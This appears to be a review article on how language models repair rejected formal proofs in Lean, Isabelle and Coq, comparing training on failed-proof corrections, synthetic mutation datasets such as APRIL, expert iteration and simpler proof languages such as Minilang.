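# Making language models repair formal proofs reliably: new training data, symbolic abstractions or closer planner–prover integration

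## What proof repair is and what language models have to do

Proof repair means changing a formal proof that a computer has rejected so that the computer accepts it, without changing the theorem. It arises in formal verification, where people prove that a program meets its specification, and in formalised mathematics, where they write theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Specialists used to write nearly all such proofs by hand. Large language models now write a growing share of them, and because a model's first attempt often fails, much of the work is repair.

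Verified software can be very reliable, but it can also take a lot of work to produce. Ringer's doctoral thesis, *Proof Repair* (2021), gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. A tool that generates test programs found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. However, specifications and proofs made up 87% of CompCert's original 35,000 lines. For seL4, a verified operating system microkernel, the first specifications and correctness proofs ran to 480,000 lines.

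### Proof assistants and what they check

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs, and it checks the proofs mechanically. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best known. To verify a program in one of them, a person writes the program, specifies what it means for the program to be correct, and proves that the program meets that specification. Ringer gives the small example of a function that zips two lists into a list of pairs, with the specification that the result is as long as the shorter input.

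Almost all users build a proof by giving the proof assistant tactics rather than writing out the full logical detail. Tactics are commands that each perform one step, such as rewriting with a known equation or starting an induction. After each tactic, the assistant displays the proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available for each. As Lean's introductory book on programming explains, a tactic either fails with an error or turns a goal into zero or more new goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

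The tactics build a much more detailed object, the proof term. The kernel, a small trusted part of the assistant, then checks it. Lean's kernel does only this, so a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through. Rocq separates tactics from the kernel in the same way. This makes proof assistants a natural place to use language models, since it does not matter how unreliable the author of a proof is if the kernel checks the result. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly stress that the kernel establishes only that a formal statement follows from the declared logic and axioms, not that the statement captures what its author meant.

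Some verification tools generate the statements to be proved from a program and its specification. Proving these statements, called verification conditions, shows that the program meets the specification. Suppose a program adds two numbers, a and b, each below 128, and stores the sum in a byte, which holds values up to 255. One verification condition is then that a < 128 and b < 128 together imply a + b < 256. Third Bit's *Proofs*, a Lean tutorial, proves this statement with a single tactic, `omega`, which decides linear arithmetic. Automated provers such as Z3, cvc5 and E also search for proofs without guidance and are powerful within the theories they support. They often fail on goals that need induction or a new lemma, and a person or a language model then has to prove those goals.

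### Whole proofs and single steps

A model can write a proof one step at a time. It reads the current proof state and proposes a tactic, the proof assistant runs the tactic and returns the new state, and a search procedure selects which branch to extend next. A rejected step wastes little work, because the search can try another. But the model and the proof assistant have to exchange data at every step, which takes a lot of time and compute when the model is large.

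The alternative is to generate the whole proof from the theorem statement and check it afterwards. *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023) showed for the first time that this could work as well as search. The system sampled 64 complete proofs of a theorem in about 35 seconds, while an earlier search-based method took 216 seconds per theorem on the same hardware (neither figure includes checking). The model never sees the intermediate proof states. First and Ringer thought this was tolerable in Isabelle, whose proofs spell out their intermediate claims, but more of a problem in Coq, where a list of tactics is hard to follow without those states.

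When a model generates a whole proof at once, one wrong line is enough for the proof assistant to reject it, even if the rest is sound. Repair then requires deciding which parts to keep.

### An example in Lean

The claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n looks obvious. A reasonable first attempt at proving it is the tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves an equation when both sides compute to the same thing.

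```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  rfl
```

Lean rejects this. In recent versions the error has the following form:

```
Tactic `rfl` failed: The left-hand side
  0 + n
is not definitionally equal to the right-hand side
  n

n : Nat
⊢ 0 + n = n
```

The last two lines are the proof state, in which a natural number n is available and the goal after ⊢ is still open. The proof state and the error message above it make up the compiler feedback, which is what a model usually receives before it tries again.

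The failure comes from how Lean defines addition. As the official tutorial chapter, Lean's *Inductive Types*, sets out, the definition works by recursion on the second argument:

- m + 0 = m
- m + succ n = succ (m + n), where succ n is the number after n

Lean can compute 0 + n only when n is given as zero or a successor. Here n is a variable, so the computation can't start. By contrast, n + 0 = n matches the first equation in the definition of addition, so `rfl` proves it. Imperial College London's *Equality*, a page from a course for mathematicians, shows both cases and points out that the difference is not really mathematical. If Lean's designers had defined addition by recursion on the first argument, `rfl` would prove 0 + n = n and fail on n + 0 = n.

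One repair is local. Lean's library already contains the fact under the name `Nat.zero_add`, so it is enough to replace the failing line with a citation:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  exact Nat.zero_add n
```

The other repair changes the plan and proves the claim by induction on n:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
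  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

In the case `zero`, the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, which holds by computation, so `rfl` now succeeds. In the case `succ`, the induction hypothesis `ih` is 0 + k = k, and the goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The lemma `Nat.add_succ`, the second equation of the definition, turns the left side into succ (0 + k). Rewriting with `ih` gives succ k, which is the right side.

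Lean accepts both repairs, but the error message included only the location of the failure and the reason `rfl` could not work. It did not mention induction or a lemma to cite. The local repair was possible only because the fact was already in the library (or, in this case, because `omega` can prove it too). In a new project with its own definitions and few lemmas about them, induction might be the only way to repair the same mistake. So whether a failed proof has a wrong detail or a wrong plan depends partly on which lemmas and tactics are available.

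### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "repair" for at least three different jobs, and the difference lies mostly in what the repairer has to go on.

The most common repair task in current systems is to fix the model's own failed attempt, as in the `rfl` example. The repairer has the theorem, the attempt and the compiler feedback. Nobody knows whether any correct proof is close to the attempt, and if the model invented the lemma it is trying to prove, the lemma may be false. Sometimes it is best to discard the attempt.

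A different job is to fix a proof that somebody has broken on purpose. For example, someone could replace `Nat.add_succ` in the induction proof above with the similarly named `Nat.succ_add`, a true theorem about a successor on the left of the plus sign. The goal has no successor on the left, so the rewrite fails. Such a change is called a mutation, and it is an easy way to produce examples because correct proofs are plentiful and recorded failures are rare. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made about 260,000 failing proofs from some 39,000 correct ones in this way. They swapped theorems and tactics for similar ones, or had a language model rewrite part of the proof and kept the versions that failed. A mutated proof always has a known correct version close by, and usually a sound plan, but neither is guaranteed when a model's own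 proof fails.

The third job, and the oldest, is maintenance: repairing proofs that stop working because the program, its specification or a library has changed. If Lean's developers did redefine addition by recursion on the first argument, every proof of n + 0 = n by `rfl` would break, although the theorem would still be true. In practice, most breakages are more routine. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, describe the upkeep of Lean's main mathematical library, 1.9 million lines at the time, and report that the vast majority of adjustments are simple: renamed theorems, renamed files and superficial changes of syntax. Mathlib keeps an old name working for several months with a warning that gives the new one, so many of these changes can be handled without a model. Upgrades to Lean itself can also cause problems. Version 4.33.0 (2026), released in August, contained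 208 changes, and its release notes identify one new default setting as the most likely to need attention when people port their code.

In maintenance, the repairer has an old proof that once worked and, usually, a record of what changed. If the specification changed, the theorem is also new, and the repairer must prove it without altering it.

Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the others. A model that restores the correct lemma after a swap has shown that it can connect an error to a faulty line, but not that it can recognize when a proof needs induction or trace a change in one file through proofs in fifty others.

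### What the success rates count

The measures vary as much as the tasks. The usual one for proof generation is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model with a mere 5% chance per attempt would reach 56% at k = 16 and 96% at k = 64. Real curves are much flatter, because hard theorems stay hard however often the model tries. Baldur's smaller model proved 34.8% of its test theorems with 16 samples each and 40.7% with 64. Equal and independent chances would have taken it from 34.8% to about 82%. Even so, a pass@k figure means little without its k.

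Success per theorem is a looser measure than pass@k. It counts a theorem once if the system proves it within its budget, whether by fresh sampling, search or rounds of repair. Two systems with the same score may have used very different amounts of compute.

Single-shot repair is scored by the share of broken proofs a model fixes. The model gets one attempt at each failing proof, with feedback on the failure. In Wang and colleagues' test of 1,835 broken proofs, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters repaired 27.4%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a much larger model built for proving theorems, repaired 26.8%. Wang and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of proving power, since people normally run Goedel-Prover with search or repeated attempts. Several broken proofs can come from the same theorem, and the full dataset averages between six and seven per theorem.

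Wang and colleagues' 27.4% is the share of damaged proofs fixed on the first try, while Baldur's 40.7% is the share of theorems proved from scratch within 64 tries. The figures also come from different proof assistants and different theorems, so comparing them doesn't show that repairing a proof is harder than writing one.

How researchers split their data also matters. Baldur's benchmark, PISA, assigns theorems to training and test sets at random, so a model may have trained on theorems neighbouring a test theorem, some of which may have very similar proofs. CoqGym, a benchmark for Coq, holds out entire projects. First and Ringer note that the best system on CoqGym at the time proved 33.8% of its theorems, but they could not tell how much of the gap between the two benchmarks came from the data, the proof assistant or the method. Held-out projects are the more relevant test for someone starting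 a new verified project.

### From proof engineering to Baldur

Automated proof search is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1956, Newell and Simon described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. Proof repair became a separate subject much later, once verified systems had grown large enough to need maintenance. Ringer quotes an earlier warning, from a 1977 critique of verification, that real programs keep changing and that verifying the changed version might be no easier than verifying the original.

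Ringer's PUMPKIN PATCH tools for Coq use the change that broke a proof to repair it, whereas ordinary proof automation searches for a new proof from scratch. The tools compare the old and new versions of a definition or proof, extract the difference, and apply it to other proofs broken by the same change. They do this on proof terms, where the structure is explicit, then translate the result back into tactics that a person can read and edit. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to changes in datatypes. In one case study, the tool converted functions and proofs about unary numbers, which are built from zero by repeatedly adding one, to use binary numbers.

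None of these tools needs a language model, and work on them continues. *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (2026) gives a mathematical account of which datatype changes such tools can handle. Each tool is limited to the kinds of change its designers foresaw. In the talk abstract *Language Models For Formal Proof*, Ringer treats symbolic methods and language models as complementary, because symbolic methods offer strong guarantees but little flexibility, while language models are flexible but unreliable.

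Baldur brought language models into proof repair in 2023. It started from a proof that the system had written and Isabelle had rejected, rather than one broken by a changed definition. A second model received the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and wrote a new proof. To train this repair model, First and Ringer had their generation model attempt every theorem in the training set once. They kept the failures with their error messages and used the original human-written proofs as the correct answers. Because a human-written proof might have nothing in common with the failed attempt, the model was learning to use the error to write another proof more than to edit the failed one.

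On the 6,336 test theorems, one round of repair after one attempt proved 266 more, or 4.2%. Any second attempt would have produced most of that gain. With equal compute, about eight attempts with one repair each proved 36.3% of the theorems and 16 fresh attempts proved 34.8%, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. A version of the repair model that saw the failed proof without the error message did no better than fresh attempts with the same compute, which suggests that the useful information was in the message. A second round of repair helped a little more. First and Ringer also saw a limit in their training data, because Isabelle reports the first error it finds, typically in the opening lines of a proof, so the model mostly learned to deal with early mistakes.

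Later work extended the idea to other proof assistants and to more rounds of repair. In *Neural approaches to theorem search & proof repair* (2024), Reichel built neural tools for Coq that reuse existing proofs. By 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, several Lean systems were adding compiler feedback to the prompt and regenerating the proof over many rounds.

### The disagreement

Researchers disagree about what would make such loops dependable. One proposal is to train models on failed proofs paired with their corrections, since public libraries contain finished proofs but almost none of the failed attempts that preceded them. Another is to have the model write in a simpler symbolic language, which a program then translates into the proof assistant's exact syntax. A third is to couple the planner, which chooses the lemmas, cases and inductions, more closely to the prover, which has to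 close the resulting goals, so that the system detects bad plans early. Other researchers think a strong general model needs no special help beyond a simple loop of writing a proof, checking it and trying again.

The best systems now solve the standard competition benchmarks, such as the Olympiad-style problems of miniF2F, but that doesn't settle whether they can repair proofs reliably in practice. This is partly because of cost: many attempts at one prize problem are affordable, but a project on the scale of seL4 has a great many proofs, any of which may soon break again. Competition problems also use familiar mathematics, whereas a company's verified code rests on definitions that no model has seen. And because a benchmark score is an average, a system that repairs most proofs may still fail on the particular one an engineer needs to fix a failing build.

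## The case for training on failed proofs and their corrections

Public proof libraries contain many correct proofs but almost no broken proofs paired with the compiler feedback and the change that fixed them. Some researchers think this is a major reason why language models trained on these libraries repair proofs unreliably, since repair involves text that was rare in their training data.

*OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has plenty of verified proofs but lacks records of how proofs fail and how models or people repair them. Of the nine open Lean datasets it compares, only two include any compiler feedback, and none include repairs over several rounds.

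Training only on finished proofs can leave a model unable to use feedback. In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper from Amazon, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai tested existing models on the competition problems of miniF2F. Each model got either eight independent attempts at a problem or eight attempts in sequence, with Lean's response after each one. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built for Lean, solved many problems at the first attempt but very few more after receiving Lean's error messages. It often stopped producing valid Lean and generated incoherent text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, had low accuracy overall but did considerably better with feedback than with independent attempts. Writing Lean and using Lean's feedback seem to be partly separate skills.

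The proposed remedy is to fine-tune models on examples of this form:

(theorem, failed proof, compiler feedback) → corrected proof

The hard part is getting enough failed proofs and their corrections. Researchers either damage correct proofs on purpose or collect a model's failed attempts to prove theorems.

### Damaging correct proofs

Wang and colleagues call their dataset of mutated proofs APRIL (Automated Proof Repair in Lean). They started with 56,090 proofs from three public collections and kept the 39,492 that compiled under one version of Lean. Most of these are short. About 41% are fragments of Mathlib proofs, which average four lines, while the competition proofs written by human annotators average 51.

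They then made four kinds of mutation:

- For a theorem mutation, they replaced one theorem name in the proof with a similar theorem from a search engine for Lean. The replacement often differs only in a hypothesis or in its conclusion, so the error may appear well below the altered line. This gave 154,870 failing proofs.
- For a tactic mutation, they replaced between one and three tactics with others that do a similar job. For example, `nlinarith` can multiply hypotheses together and so derive xy > 0 from x > 0 and y > 0, but `linarith` handles only linear arithmetic and fails. This gave 62,150.
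- For a line mutation, they deleted one line and asked DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, to restore it. They kept the result if it was wrong. This gave 18,319.
- For a multi-line mutation, they deleted everything after a random point, up to half of the proof, and asked DeepSeek-V3 to finish it. This gave 24,786.

Wang and colleagues checked every altered proof in Lean and discarded those that still compiled. That left 260,125 failing proofs, each with its error message, the line of the error and the proof state at that point. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short explanation of each error and suggested a fix. For swapped theorems and tactics, its prompt included the original and the replacement, so it did not have to infer the cause of the error.

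To stop answers from leaking, Wang and colleagues kept all broken versions of a theorem together in either the training data or the test data, and gave every theorem the same placeholder name.

Fine-tuning on the data improved three models. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, went from repairing 1.1% of the test proofs to 27.4%. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a specialised prover, rose from 15.5% to 34.6%, and Kimina-Prover-8B from 11.1% to 31.9%. The fine-tuned 8B Goedel model also beat the 32B version, which repaired 26.8% without fine-tuning on this data. Part of Qwen's improvement may come from learning Lean, because the original model could repair almost nothing. The 1,835 test errors come from only 200 theorems, so the scores are less certain than the sample size suggests.

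Models repaired fewer proofs when they trained on explanations as well as corrections. Qwen3-4B repaired 31.2% of the proofs when it trained only on corrections and 27.4% when it also trained on explanations. Goedel-8B's repair rate dropped by 2.1 percentage points and Kimina-8B's by 5.0. However, the training made Qwen's explanations more useful to another model. DeepSeek repaired 4% of broken proofs with explanations from the original Qwen and 29% with explanations from the fine-tuned Qwen.

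Wang and colleagues describe this as a small demonstration. The training explanations for swapped theorems contrast the wrong theorem with the right one. A model that imitates them may therefore just be naming the right theorem, which is most of the repair.

### Which errors the training helps with

Repair rates differ greatly between kinds of error, which the overall scores don't show. The table gives the percentage of broken proofs each model repaired, with the number of test proofs of each kind in brackets.

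| Model | Theorem (1,093) | Tactic (398) | Line (200) | Multi-line (144) | All (1,835) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 26.8 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 27.4 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 7.9 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B, fine-tuned | 34.1 | 38.9 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 31.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 12.7 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 15.5 |
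| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, fine-tuned | 36.8 | 41.7 | 18.5 | 20.8 | 34.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 23.0 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 26.8 |

In counts calculated from these percentages, fine-tuning raised Goedel-8B's repairs from about 217 to 568 on the 1,491 proofs with a swapped theorem or tactic. On the 344 proofs where DeepSeek wrote the error, its repairs went from 68 to 67. The 32B model repaired about 104 of those 344 without APRIL training. Qwen3-4B improved from about 5 repairs to 51 on the DeepSeek errors, but it started with almost no ability in Lean.

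The paper's discussion gives 42.5% as the best result on tactic errors and 13.5% as the best on line errors, but the highest scores in the table are 41.7% and 28.5%. The table is probably more reliable, because averaging its scores for the four kinds of error, weighted by the number of proofs of each kind, reproduces the overall scores.

This matters because the line and multi-line errors, which come from DeepSeek's failed attempts to write a correct proof, are the closest thing in APRIL to natural errors. But a model can fix a swapped theorem without understanding much of the proof, by looking for a name that seems out of place and trying a similar one. It can learn this habit from APRIL, where more than four in five errors are swaps.

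A more charitable explanation is that the models saw too few line and multi-line errors, which make up only about 16% of the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind of error, Goedel-8B without explanations repaired 25.5% of line errors and 24.3% of multi-line errors, which is better than the original 8B model but still below the 32B one. These errors may also be harder to repair, since DeepSeek had already failed on those lines.

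### Realistic errors are hard to make

Wang and colleagues tried several other ways of producing errors before they settled on these four, and an appendix to their paper describes what went wrong:

- When they asked a model to add an "interesting" error to a proof, it made the same few superficial changes again and again, even with more random sampling.
- They then named well-known Lean pitfalls in the prompt, such as rewriting under a binder. The model often ignored the pitfall and changed the theorem statement or deleted five to ten lines. Many of the altered proofs still compiled.
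- Translating a single line into English and back produced errors that made no sense in context. Translating the whole proof produced a different proof.
- A round trip through Rocq also produced a different proof. After a round trip through Lean 3, many proofs still compiled, and the rest tended to fail for overly simple reasons.
- When they deleted lines from the middle of a proof, the models that filled the gap took no account of the code after it. This happened even with Gemini 3, a much stronger model.

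They also collected natural failures by having a small Kimina prover attempt the theorems, then gave the failed proofs to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B to repair. Goedel usually wrote a new proof from scratch, so the resulting pairs did not show how to correct the old one.

### Collecting a model's own failures

Other groups have had more success with natural failures. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained Goedel-Prover-V2, the baseline in the APRIL tests, partly on corrections of such failures, which they generated with an early version of their prover and the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many outputs and training makes the successful ones more likely. In this stage, the model had to write a whole proof for half of the inputs and make a first correction to a failed proof for the other half. They used only problems that the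 model solved sometimes, but no more than 75% of the time, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves.

With two rounds of correction per sample, the 32B model's pass@32 on miniF2F rose from 88.1% to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, it solved 57 instead of 43. The samples with correction also used more computation, so these gains don't come entirely from better use of feedback. But when Lin and colleagues removed only the error messages, performance fell significantly. First and Ringer had found the same with Baldur in Isabelle. Reinforcement learning improved correction more than it improved writing proofs from scratch. Lin and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier fine-tuning stage had too few good examples of correction.

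Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, offer a reason why a fairly small number of such examples might be enough. Provers fail in countless ways, but Lean reports these failures with a small number of messages. For one Kimina prover on miniF2F, three messages made up just over half of all errors: `linarith` found no contradiction, an identifier was unknown, or goals remained unsolved. Write Φ(c) for the message that Lean returns for a failed proof c, with variable names and similar details removed. All the failed proofs with the same message then form a group:

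Ψ(c) = {c′ : Φ(c′) = Φ(c)}

A model learns about one theorem from a correct proof. If failed proofs in the same group tend to need similar repairs, it can learn something about the whole group from each repair, including proofs of theorems it has never seen. This similarity is a hypothesis, and it is more plausible for unknown identifiers than for unsolved goals, which can have almost any cause.

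To collect the data, Li and colleagues had a prover attempt each training problem several times and paired one of its failures with one of its correct proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning that leads from the error to the fix. The training set also contained an equal number of correct proofs written without repair, to preserve the prover's original ability.

After fine-tuning on this set, they ran a second stage, expert iteration, in which the new model attempted more problems, repeatedly repaired its own latest failure, and then trained on the runs that succeeded. This stage is meant to keep up with the model's changing mistakes, because a proof that has been repaired twice fails in different ways from a first draft. The two stages together used about 11,200 repair examples for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, less than a twentieth of the number in APRIL.

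Their results let us separate the effect of the data from that of the loop. All the versions in the table below start from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and have a budget of 64 attempts per problem. In the repair loop, the program chooses at random between making a fresh attempt and repairing any earlier failure.

| Version | miniF2F (%) | ProofNet (%) | MathOlympiadBench (%) | PutnamBench (solved, of 660) |
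|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts, no new training | 84.4 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 32 |
| Fresh attempts, trained on 43,000 more correct proofs | 84.8 | 19.1 | 12.5 | 28 |
| Repair loop, no new training | 84.0 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 46 |
| Repair loop, after fine-tuning | 84.8 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 47 |
| Repair loop, after expert iteration | 84.4 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 63 |

Training on more correct proofs barely helped, which supports the claim that a shortage of finished proofs isn't the field's main problem. Of the 31 additional PutnamBench problems solved, 14 came from the loop alone, although Goedel-Prover-V2 had already learned some self-correction. Fine-tuning on the collected pairs added one more, and expert iteration added 16. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, the loop did better before expert iteration than after it. So the useful examples seem to be the model's own recent failures,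 and even these help mainly on the harder competition problems.

OProver repeats this kind of cycle on a larger scale. In each round, the prover receives the theorem, similar proofs from a database, its last attempt and Lean's feedback, and writes a new proof. Ma and colleagues split the successful sessions into single steps and obtained 280,000 repair examples from 164,000 sessions that needed at least one repair. They trained the prover on these, then ran it again to collect more. The 32B version's pass@32 on miniF2F rose from 84.7% to 88.1% after one cycle and to 93.3% after two. Each cycle also included reinforcement learning and added proofs to the database, so the repair examples account for only part of the gain. In a separate test, removing the feedback rounds lowered the PutnamBench score from 11.3% to 7.0%. This also removed the later attempts, so the drop overstates the value of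 the feedback itself.

Li and colleagues show the model only its most recent attempt and the resulting errors, as do Ma and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues found that this approach solved 58.6% of miniF2F, compared with 50.4% when they kept the whole conversation. The position of the error message also seems to matter. In a small test by Li and colleagues, a model that saw each message at the line where the error occurred solved 284 of 477 problems, compared with 246 for one that saw all the messages at the end of the proof.

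### Mixing natural and synthetic errors

Corrections of natural failures are scarce because they exist only when some attempt eventually succeeds. The theorems a model most needs help with therefore yield none. To get more from each run, *TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) kept every successful fix, even when the proof as a whole failed. From 2,000 problems, it collected 1,822 verified proofs of theorems and subgoals but only 334 corrections. Tao and Xu conclude that general-purpose models are poor at repairing Lean code from error messages, but they tested Gemini 3 Flash and other models from 2025, and current models are much stronger. They have not yet measured whether training on the corrections helps.

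Gupta and colleagues had Goedel-Prover-V2-32B generate many proofs of the same theorems and paired the failed proofs with correct ones. This gave them about 13,000 corrections of whole proofs and 2,000 corrections of proof sketches, in which Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for the missing parts. They found few examples of small mistakes in single tactics, so they asked Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, to insert such mistakes into correct proofs, and kept 12,000 altered proofs that Lean rejected.

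Qwen3-8B went through three phases of training. The first, on finished proofs alone, raised its score on miniF2F from 6% to 38.9% with eight turns per problem, but the model solved very few problems after the first turn and did better with eight independent attempts. In the second phase it learned to write a sketch and then fill in the gaps, and in the third it trained on the corrections as well. It then reached 50.4% when given the full conversation and the 58.6% mentioned above when given only the latest attempt. Four such sessions per problem raised the score to 68.9%.

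Gupta and colleagues checked how the model solved problems after the first turn, and found that the third phase greatly increased the number of real errors it fixed, rather than gaps it filled. In one example, the model had to prove that y = 10 if √(19 + 3y) = 7. It first wrote a correct sketch with three intermediate claims. It then tried to rewrite with a theorem, `Real.sqrt_sq_eq_iff`, that does not exist, and Lean reported an unknown constant. On its next turn, the model replaced the name with `Real.sq_sqrt`, and Lean accepted the proof. These results are strong evidence that a model can learn from examples to use feedback. They don't show which examples matter, because the third phase also repeated all the data of the second, and nobody trained a version on only the natural or only the synthetic corrections. Gupta and colleagues leave the best mixture to future work.

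### Do written diagnoses help?

Several of these datasets include text that explains the error, on the theory that a model should learn to diagnose before it edits. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this most elaborately in *daVinci-Prover*. They collected failed proofs with feedback and reference corrections, and had a stronger model write a diagnosis of each failure in four parts: the location of the error, its symptom, its cause and a proposed fix. Each example then gives a revision plan and the corrected lemma or proof. The corpus has about a million of these examples, which make up 11% of its 33.7 billion tokens. The rest includes examples of splitting theorems into lemmas, comparisons of possible next tactics, and full records of a model working with Lean and other tools.

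Zhu and colleagues use this corpus for mid-training, a large round of training between general pre-training and final fine-tuning. Mid-training Qwen3-8B on it raised pass@1 by an average of 13.7 points on three benchmarks, compared with the same fine-tuning alone. A version that started from OProver's base model, which had gone through 65 billion tokens of mid-training, gained less. The corpus improved newer models by smaller margins. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 22.3% to 24.9% on PutnamBench at pass@8, and from 92.6% to 93.9% on miniF2F.

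Zhu and colleagues did not test the revision examples separately, but they compared the records of tool use with the rest of the corpus, again on Qwen3.5-9B. The 8.4 billion tokens of tool-use records improved scores on the three benchmarks by 1.4, 3.8 and 0.6 points. The other 25.3 billion tokens, which include the diagnoses, improved them by 0.4, 1.4 and 0.7 points. Both sets together did better than either alone. Records of a model making and fixing mistakes thus seem to improve performance more per token than carefully written lessons, at least on two of the three benchmarks.

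Li and colleagues also found little benefit from outside advice. They gave a Kimina prover two attempts at each of 477 problems. It solved 277 when the second attempt was independent of the first, and 280 when Claude helped it refine the failed attempt. A version fine-tuned on repairs solved 284 without Claude's help. Li and colleagues call this last gain substantial, but the best and worst results differ by only seven problems.

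Zhu and colleagues also measured how often a single edit repairs a proof that has just failed. On PutnamBench problems, their trained 9B model succeeded 3.8% of the time and their trained 35B model 3.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general-purpose model that had generated their training data, succeeded 6.6% of the time.

### Whether synthetic errors are realistic enough

The main objection to a dataset like APRIL is that a mutated proof is always close to a sound one, while a model's own failed proof may not be. Li and colleagues give an example in which a model had to prove that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20. It first tried to show by induction on n + 1 that 4^(n+1) leaves remainder 4 when divided by 12. This fails in the base case, where n + 1 is replaced by 0, because 4^0 = 1. No single-line change would have fixed that induction. The model repaired the proof by using induction on n to prove the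 divisibility claim directly.

Wang and colleagues reply that their errors are realistic in the ways that matter, because the message, location and proof state all come from Lean, and choosing a theorem that almost fits is a common mistake in real work. They also argue that theorem errors make up a large share of APRIL because such mismatches are common. This argument is weak, since the share depends on how many theorem names the original proofs contain and how many replacements the program tried. Theorem swaps also rarely produce unknown identifiers, one of the most frequent natural errors, because a swap normally inserts a name that exists. Unknown identifiers made up 16% of the Kimina prover's errors on miniF2F and 40% of those in its training data.

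Wang and colleagues also make a practical argument. When they passed one model's natural failures to another model, they got new proofs instead of corrections. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they inspected 200 random examples from each of their four training sets, judging that between 186 and 198 in each set built on the failed attempt. A likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues took the failed and the correct proof from the same prover, which tends to approach a theorem in similar ways each time.

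On balance, the evidence favours natural failures over synthetic ones, especially fresh failures from the model being trained. Goedel-8B made no progress on DeepSeek's errors, and fine-tuning solved one extra PutnamBench problem, compared with 16 for expert iteration. Synthetic errors remain useful for mistakes that are rare in the natural data, and Gupta and colleagues used them for this purpose. But none of these studies trained the same model on equal amounts of each and tested it on natural failures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

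More data of either kind may also do little for some errors. Li and colleagues measured how often their trained model fixed each type of error on the miniF2F problems that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The model fixed 4% of errors where Lean could not synthesize something it needed, such as evidence that a type supports an operation. It fixed 0.07% of errors where `linarith` found no contradiction, even though these made up a quarter of the errors in its training data. This error means only that the available facts do not imply the goal by linear arithmetic. The proof may lack a lemma, or the model may be trying to prove an intermediate claim that is false.

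## The case for giving the model a simpler symbolic language

Some researchers think language models fail at formal proofs largely because they have to write so much formal text. Besides its main idea, a proof in Lean or Isabelle includes exact lemma names, references to earlier facts and many small inferences that a mathematician would leave out. Models are fairly good at finding the idea but much less reliable at the rest. These researchers would have the model write the plan in a simpler language and have ordinary programs fill in the names, references and small inferences.

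A simpler symbolic language is appealing because it can prevent some common errors, such as unknown identifiers. Training on corrections can teach a model to make fewer of these errors, but a language can also be designed so that an invented lemma name doesn't cause one.

### Minilang

Isabelle's usual proof language, Isar, imitates the prose of a mathematics paper. *IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes Isar pleasant for people but hard for models. A step in Isar can refer to the previous fact as `this`, and connecting words control which facts the next step can use. `moreover` and `ultimately` collect facts for a later step, while `also` and `finally` chain them, for example to get a ≤ c from a ≤ b and b ≤ c. The two pairs mean almost the same in English, so a model can easily pick the wrong one. Isar also has several ways of writing the same step, which leaves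 fewer training examples of each. The paper cites another group's system in which syntax errors accounted for 76% of failures.

Their replacement, Minilang, has 16 commands where Isar has more than 29. Every fact gets a name, and later steps refer to it by that name. `HAVE` states an intermediate claim, `CONSIDER` introduces an object with a given property or splits the proof into cases, and `END` closes a goal. Part of a proof that √2 is irrational might look like this, where `dvd` means "divides" and `eq` is the earlier fact m² = 2n²:

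```
HAVE sq_even: "2 dvd m^2" END WITH eq
HAVE m_even: "2 dvd m" END WITH sq_even
```

The model leaves it to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool, to prove that m must be even if m² is. `END` passes this goal to Sledgehammer, which selects lemmas likely to help and sends them with the goal to automated provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer rebuilds it inside Isabelle's kernel. *Thor* (2022) had already shown how a language model could leave small inferences to this tool. In Minilang, the names after `WITH` are only hints, and Sledgehammer ignores any that don't exist. However, Sledgehammer is not very good at induction, as *HybridProver* (2025) points out, so the model still has to choose the induction.

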